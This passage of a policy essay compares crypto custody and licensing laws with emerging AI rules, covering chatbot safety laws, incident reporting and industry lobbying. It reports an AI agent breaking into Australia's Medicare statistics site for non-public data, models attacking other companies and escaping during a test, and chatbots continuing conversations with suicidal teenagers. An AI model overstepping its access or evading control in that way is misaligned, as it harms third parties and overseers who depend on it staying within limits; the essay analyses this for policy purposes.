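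Japan's custody rules have survived the FTX collapse, the DMM theft and four prime ministers, though all four came from the same party. In December 2025 an FSA advisory panel recommended moving crypto from payments law to securities law, banning insider trading and requiring exchanges to keep reserves against theft. These changes would build on the custody rules, and the government planned a bill for 2026.

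A law passed soon after a failure is not necessarily a response to it. Japan's parliament passed its stablecoin law in June 2022, less than a month after Terra collapsed, but the government had submitted the bill in March, so the law was not a response to the collapse. The Financial Services Agency (2022) describes a system in which only banks, money-transfer firms and trust companies can issue stablecoins, which rules out a coin like TerraUSD.

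### New York, South Korea and the EU

| Place | What prompted the rule | In force | Rule for customers' coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Coincheck, 2018 | May 2020 | 95 percent offline, and a matching reserve for the rest |
| New York | A state inquiry begun in 2013, then Mt. Gox | June 2015 | Hold every coin owed, and don't lend or use any |
| South Korea | Terra, 2022 | July 2024 | 80 percent offline, with insurance or reserves |
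| EU | Facebook's plan for a currency, 2019 | December 2024 for exchanges | Keep coins separate, and pay for any lost through the firm's fault |

New York's Department of Financial Services subpoenaed bitcoin firms in 2013, months before Mt. Gox failed, but the failure strengthened its case for a licence. Its 2015 rules bar a licensed firm from selling, lending or otherwise using coins it holds for customers. FTX never had the licence, and its American exchange did not accept customers in New York. New Yorkers had to use a licensed platform or break the rules, so the licensing requirement kept most of them out of FTX.

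New York's licensing regime gave less protection against lenders. Celsius took money from thousands of New Yorkers without a licence, and the state's attorney general sued its founder only in January 2023, six months after the bankruptcy. Gemini, an exchange that the state did supervise, let customers lend their coins to an outside firm, Genesis Global Capital, through a product called Earn. Genesis stopped repaying them days after FTX failed, which froze about $900 million. The coins in Gemini's custody stayed safe, but coins lent through Earn were no longer in its custody. The Earn customers were lucky that the 2024 settlement returned their actual coins, which had more than doubled in value.

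In custody guidance issued in January 2023, the department told firms to keep customers' coins separate in their records and on the blockchain, and to treat them as the customer's property, not as a loan to the firm. Guidance is weaker than a regulation, but this guidance explained how to comply with a ban on using customers' coins that had already been in force for more than seven years. The department updated the guidance in September 2025.

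South Korea's law addresses the failure that prompted it less directly. About 280,000 Koreans had held Terra's coins, and the National Assembly passed a law to protect crypto users in June 2023. Exchanges must keep customers' cash at a bank, hold most coins offline and insure against hacks. The law also punishes insider trading and price manipulation with prison. These rules are useful, but Terra failed because its stablecoin depended on demand for Luna. The law set no rules for backing stablecoins, so an exchange could have complied fully and still listed TerraUSD.

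Failures at two exchanges have since tested the law. In November 2025 hackers took about $30 million from Upbit, the largest Korean exchange, which covered its customers' losses. In February 2026 its competitor Bithumb meant to give several hundred customers small cash prizes but instead credited them with about 620,000 bitcoins, more than ten times as many as it held. Bithumb reversed nearly all of the credits, but some customers had already sold coins. A rule on offline storage does not cover this problem, because the coins in an exchange's wallets can be safe while its internal accounts show coins that do not exist.

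The European Commission proposed the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation in September 2020, largely because Facebook had announced its own currency the year before. Negotiators agreed on the main terms in June 2022, five months before FTX failed. The collapse may have made the final vote in April 2023 easier, but the text already banned exchanges from using customers' coins for themselves. The EU could act sooner than the United States, where federal bills on exchanges were still stalled, because it had drafted its law before the collapse.

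### Firms that left or closed

All four sets of rules drove firms out. In Japan, 16 businesses were operating while they waited for registration, and most gave up after Coincheck. Kraken left Japan in 2018, returned in 2020 and left again in January 2023, citing weak markets the second time. Japan still had 30 registered exchanges on 31 March 2023, according to Chambers.

At least ten firms, including Kraken, stopped serving New York in the summer of 2015 to avoid its licence. Bitstamp, an exchange that did apply, said its application cost about $100,000. The state had issued only four licences by the end of 2017, and a start-up with little money could not realistically wait that long. South Korea lost more than half of its exchanges in 2021, before its law on user protection, when an earlier law against money laundering made them register. Only four of the remaining exchanges could at first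 offer trading in Korean won. In the EU, several large exchanges removed Tether, the world's biggest stablecoin, for European customers because its issuer had no authorisation there.

The law was meant to force some of these exits. A firm that can't show where its customers' coins are should not hold them, and Japan lost nothing when an exchange whose manager took bitcoin for himself went out of business. New York's slow licensing is harder to defend because it also kept out firms that were probably sound and left residents with fewer choices. Licensed firms faced less competition as a result and had reason to keep it that way.

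### Why the custody rules lasted

The rules that did best aimed a remedy at a point of failure that everyone could identify, and a supervisor could check that firms complied.

The Coincheck case shows why checking compliance matters. The law already required the exchange to keep customers' assets separate from its own, but the FSA let it operate before examining it. After 2018, the FSA inspected exchanges before registering them. Coins are also easier to check than most things regulators oversee. An accountant can compare the total owed to customers with the exchange's wallet balances on a public blockchain, but must also confirm that the exchange controls the keys and has not temporarily borrowed the coins.

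New York's ban had a clear remedy and a supervisor, but the supervisor could see only the firm it had licensed, so a loan to another company could undo the protection. South Korea's remedy was a poor match for the failure. The EU's weakness is supervision. A firm licensed in one member state can serve all 27, so customers across the EU can end up depending on the most lenient regulator. In July 2025 the EU's securities regulator found that Malta's regulator had approved one crypto firm before resolving some important questions about it, and in December the Commission proposed giving the EU regulator direct supervision of crypto firms.

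A narrow rule like this is also hard to campaign against. Nobody wanted to argue publicly that an exchange should be free to lend out coins it had promised to keep. The SEC's theory about which tokens were securities, by contrast, threatened exchanges' whole business, so the industry fought it for years, and a new administration abandoned it.

### Companion chatbots and teenagers

The closest AI equivalents are laws on companion chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. It agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

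New York acted first, with a provision in its May 2025 budget. California followed in October, after Garcia had testified for its bill.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator needs a protocol to detect signs and refer the user to crisis services | The operator needs a similar protocol and must publish it |
| Reminders | Users learn that the companion is not human at the start and every three hours | Known minors get a reminder every three hours that it is AI and that they should take a break |
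| Sexual content | No rule | Measures to keep explicit images from known minors |
| Who enforces | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | People who suffer an injury, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation |

California's operators must also report to the state's suicide prevention office every year from July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services.

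Neither state banned the product. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. The strictest step came from a company, Character.AI, which in November 2025 stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither law required this. The halt for minors followed the lawsuits and questions from regulators, and it applied to one firm's product, as the halts of Uber and Cruise did.

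The two laws address a real failure, in which a chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal teenager as if nothing were wrong. Their remedies are less convincing than Japan's. When Setzer used Character.AI, it already showed a notice that its characters' words were made up, so another reminder would probably not have changed much. According to the complaint by Raine's parents, ChatGPT directed him to crisis services many times, and the conversations continued. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company could therefore adopt and publish a protocol and still fail in the same way. A rule aimed more directly at the failure would require companies to test their chatbots over conversations lasting weeks and give the results to someone outside the company.

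There seems to be no public record yet of a fine under New York's law or a court award under California's. The best-known state cases, such as Kentucky's against Character.AI, rely on other laws. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer-protection and children's online safety laws. The lack of fines does not prove that companies comply, because a regulator would need the companies' private conversation logs to find a breach. It is also too early to tell whether either law will last. California's will face its first test in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office.

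### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament.

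| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows by about this date | 92 |
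| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 a.m., describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia ordered a quick review instead of restricting the use of AI agents. The review's *Terms of Reference*, set by the prime minister's department (PM&C), covered reporting duties and their thresholds, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies, and said the new duties would form part of AI legislation due in parliament in 2027, as The Express Tribune's *Australia to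 mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports. The recommendations are worded more softly than that headline. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommending only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not published the review.

A reporting deadline would shorten part of the delay. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. But for the 54 days before the discovery, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after its models attacked other companies in July. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, and the government's plan does include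 security controls throughout a model's development. The government also needs to fix its own delays, since its staff took more than a day to open the email and about nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm. A company would be liable if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery by people working for them. Australian law already punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but like the American computer-crime law it depends on what a person or company intended or knew. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences.

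Disputes would then be about which steps are reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said a company could simply disconnect the computer from the internet. That would not have worked here, because the agent's task was to do research online. OpenAI could still have limited what the agent could send to other people's servers, or reviewed its activity the same day.

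The planned obligations go well beyond late notice. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. The plan isn't yet an overreaction, since the government had announced national AI standards before it revealed the breach, and the bill is not written. Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi's call for a moratorium on building data centres until Australia regulates AI fits the failure much less well, because the agent did not need an Australian data centre to break into the portal. The government has not adopted her proposal.

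### Reporting duties borrowed from other laws

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government about such a breach, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia's existing duties to report breaches came from privacy and security laws written for other events. Those duties fall mainly on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, which was Services Australia. The agency could not report a break-in it had not noticed, and the company whose agent had broken in had no clear duty to report it.

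The reporting threshold is also a problem. *Transparency, accountability and data protection* (Hall, 2026) concludes that a breach like this one might not have met the British threshold for telling the regulator, because the data were not very sensitive and arguably nobody suffered harm or distress. Hall prefers the American rule for health data, which sets a fixed deadline once a breach affects more than 500 people. That rule would remove the discretion she objects to, but it would not have helped here, because the agent appears to have taken no patient's records and so nobody would have counted as affected.

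*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of AI incident reporting in 19 countries and the EU. It does not cover the United States or China. A reporting duty works only if it names who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon the report is due and what happens to a firm that doesn't report. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty. As of 30 July 2026, no AI developer had a binding duty to report a serious incident in any of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU.

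Eight of the 27 borrow a channel from an older system, such as financial-crime reports or data-breach notices, and seven of those eight are only guidance. Borrowing makes sense when a regulator already supervises the firms and they know where to send a report. But the borrowed channel keeps its old reporting trigger. As Schwab and colleagues explain, an AI failure, however serious, may not have to be reported if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

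Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model starts missing a kind of tumour after an update. Rules borrowed from laws on cyberattacks, privacy and fraud would not require the hospital to report the failure, because its computers still work and nobody has stolen records or money. Medical-device law might cover it, but only if the regulator counts the software as a device, and many hospital AI tools don't qualify.

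Israel made a fairly simple fix. Its anti-money-laundering authority kept its existing reporting channel but told firms to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes give rise to suspicion. India likewise added AI-assisted attacks to its existing list of events that organisations must report to its cyber-emergency team within six hours.

Laws written for AI can have the same gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models with ten incidents. Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. Under the California law, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer could know about a theft and have no duty to report it until harm occurs, and it might never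 learn of the harm. By contrast, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox, whatever happens to the patient.

Companion chatbots are harder still, because there may be no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show warning signs of a serious mental-health crisis. Requiring companies to report every such conversation would overwhelm the regulator. Gomez and colleagues instead propose the method banks use for fraud, in which a firm measures the normal rate and reports when it rises beyond an agreed limit. California's annual count of crisis referrals could become a crude version of this if companies all count the same way.

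Australia's review recommended exploring protections for developers who report near misses as well as harm, which would cover more than the borrowed laws do. What triggers the duty to report will matter more than the size of the penalty. If the 2027 bill copies the privacy act's test of likely serious harm to individuals, an agent could break into the same statistics portal again and its developer would still not have to tell anyone.

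## Industry influence over broad laws

Japan's rule on storing coins offline changes one part of an exchange's business. A law that decides which agency supervises the exchange, which tokens it can list and what it can pay its customers affects nearly everything it does, so companies have far more reason to try to influence it. American crypto companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on elections since 2023, while Congress was considering such a law. The SEC dropped the lawsuits the companies most disliked and Congress passed a law on stablecoins, but the Senate blocked the broad law they wanted.

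### Telling capture from persuasion

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, and benefit most from it, because they have more reason to lobby than their customers do. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year, and the money goes to ten firms. Each firm gains $20 million a year, enough to pay many lobbyists, while few customers would write to Congress over $2.

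A motive to lobby is weak evidence of capture. Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires and show that policy moved away from it, towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

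Japan requires exchanges to keep at least 95 percent of customers' coins offline. If exchanges had persuaded legislators to lower the requirement from 100 percent by showing that customers would otherwise wait days for withdrawals, they would have moved the rule in their favour through ordinary persuasion. An official with no ties to the industry could accept the same argument, and customers would benefit.

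Meeting records, drafts and donations can provide evidence of influence, and two versions of a text can show a shift in policy. Proving that the public ended up worse off is much harder, because it requires a comparison with a rule that never took effect.

Stigler's account of regulatory capture was partly about established firms that use rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms push officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Critics accuse crypto companies mainly of corrosive capture and AI companies of both kinds.

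### The bill that FTX's founder backed

In August 2022 Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced a bill to have the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate exchanges that sell tokens that are not securities, such as bitcoin. The CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. It can sue over fraud in ordinary sales of bitcoin, but it can't make an exchange register or follow rules on customers' money. The bill would have required exchanges to register, protect customers' assets and deal with conflicts of interest.

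Sam Bankman-Fried testified before the committee, lobbied for the bill and gave tens of millions of dollars to politicians of both parties. Some other crypto companies opposed the bill, partly because they feared it would burden decentralised exchanges, software that lets people trade without a company holding their coins.

The evidence of influence is therefore strong, but it is odd that Bankman-Fried wanted the bill, because it would have restricted the practices that caused FTX's collapse, at least at its American exchange. The bill probably would not have covered FTX's much larger exchange in the Bahamas. He may have preferred the CFTC to the SEC because the CFTC is smaller, or he may have expected his competitors to find the rules harder to meet.

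The bill lost support when FTX failed, although nobody had shown that its customer protections were wrong. As a result, the public did not get rules aimed at the kind of failure that had just happened.

### Fairshake and the stablecoin law

The crypto industry regained its political influence in about two years. In 2023, while the SEC was suing the largest exchanges, Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new super PAC called Fairshake. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties.

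The crypto industry spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 cycle, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026). About $40 million went against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat. The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, so the result is weak evidence of what Ohio's voters thought of it, but other senators could see that opposing the industry might put their seats at risk.

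President Trump signed the stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025. For every dollar of coins, issuers must hold a dollar in cash, bank deposits or other safe assets such as short-term government debt, and they must report on those reserves every month. A coin like TerraUSD could not meet these requirements. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders have first claim on the reserves.

*Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) links the law to the dozens of crypto-friendly lawmakers the industry helped elect in 2024. The industry's influence is plain, but the law's main provision protects customers from the kind of failure that ruined Terra's customers. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for the law. It takes full effect by January 2027, so supervisors have not yet enforced it in a crisis.

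### What the Clarity Act would have changed

The day before Trump signed the stablecoin law, the House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act by 294 to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour. The bill addressed which tokens count as securities, a question the SEC had left open when it dropped its lawsuits. In the House version, the SEC would oversee a company that sold a new token to raise money. Once no person or group controlled the token's blockchain, people could trade the token as a commodity under the CFTC's supervision. In the Ripple case, Judge Torres had similarly distinguished sales to institutions from trades between strangers.

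The Senate's version ran to more than 600 pages. It split oversight between the two agencies but gave most of it to the CFTC, by far the smaller one, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics thought the industry wanted the CFTC in charge to avoid close scrutiny, but crypto executives denied this.

In January 2026 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew the company's support for the bill the night before the Senate Banking Committee was due to vote on it, and the committee postponed the vote.

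By August, the unresolved issues included ethics rules, legal protection for software developers and the rewards that exchanges pay on stablecoins, according to *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*, a bulletin from the law firm Paul Hastings (Daniel, Sibbitt et al., 2026).

The ethics dispute concerned President Trump's crypto interests. He launched a token in his own name days before he took office in 2025, and his family's company, World Liberty Financial, issues a stablecoin. Democrats wanted the bill to stop presidents and other senior officials from profiting from crypto businesses while in office. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The president, who appoints the heads of the SEC and the CFTC, had a family stake in the industry they would regulate, whereas theories of capture usually assume that an industry influences officials from outside.

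The dispute over rewards came from a gap in the stablecoin law, which bans issuers from paying interest on their coins but doesn't clearly stop an exchange from doing something similar. Suppose an issuer keeps $1 million of reserves in government debt at 4 percent and earns $40,000 a year. It can't pay that to the people who hold its coins, but it can pay $38,000 to the exchange that brought in the customers, and the exchange can give them $35,000 as "rewards". To a customer, that looks much like a savings account paying 3.5 percent.

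Banks say that if stablecoins paid rewards, customers would move their deposits into them and leave community banks with less money to lend. Exchanges answer that banks want to keep paying savers very little. Either side could accuse the other of capture, because each wanted Congress to restrict or protect rewards to suit its own business. Banning rewards might help people who borrow from small banks and hurt people who save.

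### The September vote and the midterms

The Senate voted on 15 September 2026 on whether to take up the bill. The motion needed 60 votes and got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Three of the Republicans were worried about community banks, Davis-Diver reports, and the fourth, Thom Tillis, switched to no for procedural reasons. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) gives the count as 50 to 49, probably because that would have been the result without his switch.

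The bill would have failed even without the Republican defections, because it needed seven Democratic votes on top of all 53 Republicans and got none. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in closely divided Georgia, voted no despite the industry's threats to repeat what it had done in Ohio. Party politics probably contributed, since the election was seven weeks away and Trump had championed the bill. But Democrats had also been negotiating over specific provisions for months, and many House Democrats had supported an earlier version.

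In November, Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat, although the industry had spent $64 million to stop him. Estimates of the industry's total midterm spending range from about $170 million in Grigera Naón (2026), *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, to roughly $200 million in Lang and Price's report.

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported the losing side.

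A committee can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates in safe seats. If it backs 80 certain winners and 20 candidates with even chances, about 90 percent of its candidates will win, even if its money changes no result. Its influence comes from lawmakers' fear that it could defeat them, and Brown's victory weakened that fear. Some progressive candidates in Democratic primaries had also successfully attacked opponents over their ties to crypto.

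The Clarity Act expires on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate revives it. Cynthia Lummis, its leading Republican supporter, was still arguing for it in November. She rejected the Democrats' complaint that companies could sell stock-like investments as tokens, saying the bill already covered anything "functionally equivalent to a security". Daodu thinks it is unlikely to pass before the deadline. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats are discussing a broader bill that would build on Maxine Waters' proposed bill of rights for crypto investors.

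### The agencies carry on without the law

In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, the CFTC allowed ordinary crypto trading on futures exchanges it already supervised. According to Daniel and colleagues, its chairman, Michael Selig, said in August 2026 that the agency had prepared further rules and would go ahead with them whether or not the bill passed. He hoped to finish before the administration ended and was ready to write joint rules with the SEC on the boundary between the two agencies' authority.

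Formal rules would be harder to drop than the SEC's lawsuits were, but an agency can't give itself new powers. Without a new statute, the CFTC still can't force every exchange that sells bitcoin to register. The next Congress could also use a simple majority to cancel any rules the CFTC finishes in the administration's last months, if the new president agreed.

### Regulation or legitimacy?

Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, argued before the vote that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, and that critics of crypto should want it regulated as much as its supporters do. The bill would have put exchanges under a federal regulator and set rules that didn't change with each president. His argument is reasonable, since the industry has been subject to two opposite policies in four years under the same statute.

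Opponents said the rules were too lenient and that the law would make them permanent. Davis-Diver adds that an official framework gives an industry full of fraud an appearance of legitimacy. That appearance does attract customers, which is why the bankrupt crypto company in the FDIC's warnings had falsely claimed government insurance. But the objection holds only when the rules protect customers poorly. Japan's registration system also made crypto look respectable, and FTX's customers there got their coins back.

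Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which alternative the bill is compared with. It might well have added protection relative to the SEC's present policy, but it would probably have reduced protection relative to Gensler's lawsuits or a stricter bill from the next Congress.

| Outcome | Evidence of influence | How policy moved | Did the public lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC drops its exchange cases, 2025 | Strong: donations and a friendly administration | Away from old registration duties | Disputed |
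| Stablecoin law, 2025 | Strong: election spending and lobbying | Towards written rules on reserves | Probably not on reserves |
| Clarity Act, 2026 | Strong: election spending and Coinbase's part in the drafting | No change, because the bill failed | No law to judge |

The dropped cases are the best candidate for corrosive capture. Trump had promised crypto supporters during the 2024 campaign that he would fire Gensler, the industry spent heavily that year, and the policy reversed within weeks of the inauguration. The charge of capture is plausible but unproven, because there is no proof that the public lost anything. Registration might have forced exchanges to separate the jobs they combine, but the SEC could also have lost on appeal, and customers would then have gotten nothing from the lawsuits except delay.

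### AI companies copy the method

Leading the Future, modeled on Fairshake, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm also funds Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the group also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

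Public First, a competing network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, using White's tracker, that the two networks spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

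The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on the most advanced AI models. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The industry's money helped to defeat Bores, who came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

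Both networks then became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the largest of these races, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

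Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including some backed by the pro-safety side. Republicans did badly in general that year, so these defeats can't show how voters felt about AI regulation. The data-centre votes are better evidence of hostility to the industry, though they were about buildings, not model safety.

### Attempts to override state laws

AI companies' most important request in Washington is pre-emption, in which a federal law cancels state laws on the same subject. Companies say fifty sets of rules would be expensive and contradictory. Critics reply that Congress has passed no general AI law, so cancelling state rules would leave nothing in their place.

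| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A House budget bill would stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed the provision, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers try again, with the annual defence bill as the likely vehicle | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | An order can't cancel a state law by itself |
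| June 2026 | A draft House bill would freeze some state AI laws for three years | Not law by early December |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covered the second attempt as it began, less than five months after the Senate's 99-to-1 vote.

The 2026 draft, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the most interesting because it offered federal rules in return for limits on state ones. States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", but large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

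House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Whether such a trade is capture depends on what the audits would achieve. If auditors could stop an unsafe release, the public might gain more from one strong federal rule than from a few weak state ones. If they could only write reports, companies would have avoided new state rules for three years while giving up very little in return.

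### New York's law before and after the governor's changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act offers better evidence of a policy shift than any federal bill, because its original and amended versions can be compared. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

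| | As the legislature passed it | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spend over $100 million on training | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned where there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

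The changes moved the law towards what the industry wanted, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result. Leading the Future spent more than two and a half times the new maximum fine campaigning against Bores alone. The evidence of industry influence is good, but Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's for practical reasons.

It is again hard to show that the public lost much. The original bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, seemingly its most valuable part, would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test before any release. The 72-hour deadline, which survived, is more relevant to the incidents of 2026 and much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027.

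David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants rules only the leading labs could meet doesn't fit either version well, because small competitors would be exempt and the burden would fall on the established companies. His accusation would have more force against a licence that every developer needed, since at least ten firms left New York over its crypto licence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

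The speed is an advantage, since the companies will have auditors about three months after signing, while Australia's law on AI incidents is not due in parliament until 2027. But they will hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, and an auditor can't properly check a company's controls without knowing what those controls should be.

Each company will also choose its own auditor, as is normal in finance. FTX collapsed despite clean audits of its 2021 accounts from two accounting firms, one of which, Prager Metis, settled SEC charges in 2024 over the quality of its work. An AI auditor would need access to internal tests and the freedom to publish bad results, and a company that dislikes these terms can look for a more accommodating firm.

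The accord has no penalties of its own. The FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception, as it treats false advertising, but it would have to choose to sue companies that the White House had just praised. A later president could ignore the accord as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order on safety tests. The accord would be more durable if Congress wrote the audits into law.

### What the incidents did to the companies' bargaining power

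By mid-September 2026 lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, although McDaniel thought regulation might take a while (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The administration, which had spent 2025 attacking AI regulation, was asking companies to hire auditors. Both changes suggest that the summer's incidents weakened the companies' position.

The companies were in trouble before the incidents, however. Leading the Future fought its most expensive race in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Rick Claypool of the campaign-finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared that AI would take jobs. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The incidents made the companies more unpopular, but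 no poll or vote so far separates their effect from that of the other causes.

An industry's unpopularity also has a limited effect on the law. FTX's collapse left crypto companies with little support in Washington, yet Congress passed a law they wanted 32 months later. The SEC sued more of them after the collapse, which gave them a reason to organise. AI companies already have political committees, and after an incident they may spend their money more effectively than they have so far.

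The balance of power makes any broad federal AI law difficult for now. Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes pre-emption on the companies' terms unlikely, but Trump can veto a strict law that the companies oppose. Until one side compromises, the binding American rules on the most advanced models will be mostly those of California and New York.

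## Which kinds of incident lead to which response

FTX's collapse sent its founder to prison and helped prolong the pause on crypto at American banks, but Congress still has not passed a law on how exchanges must treat customers' money. Japan already had such a law because of two earlier thefts. Political scientists and legal scholars have several theories about why only some failures change the law, and the crypto and AI cases are a rough test of those theories.

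### Policy windows and focusing events

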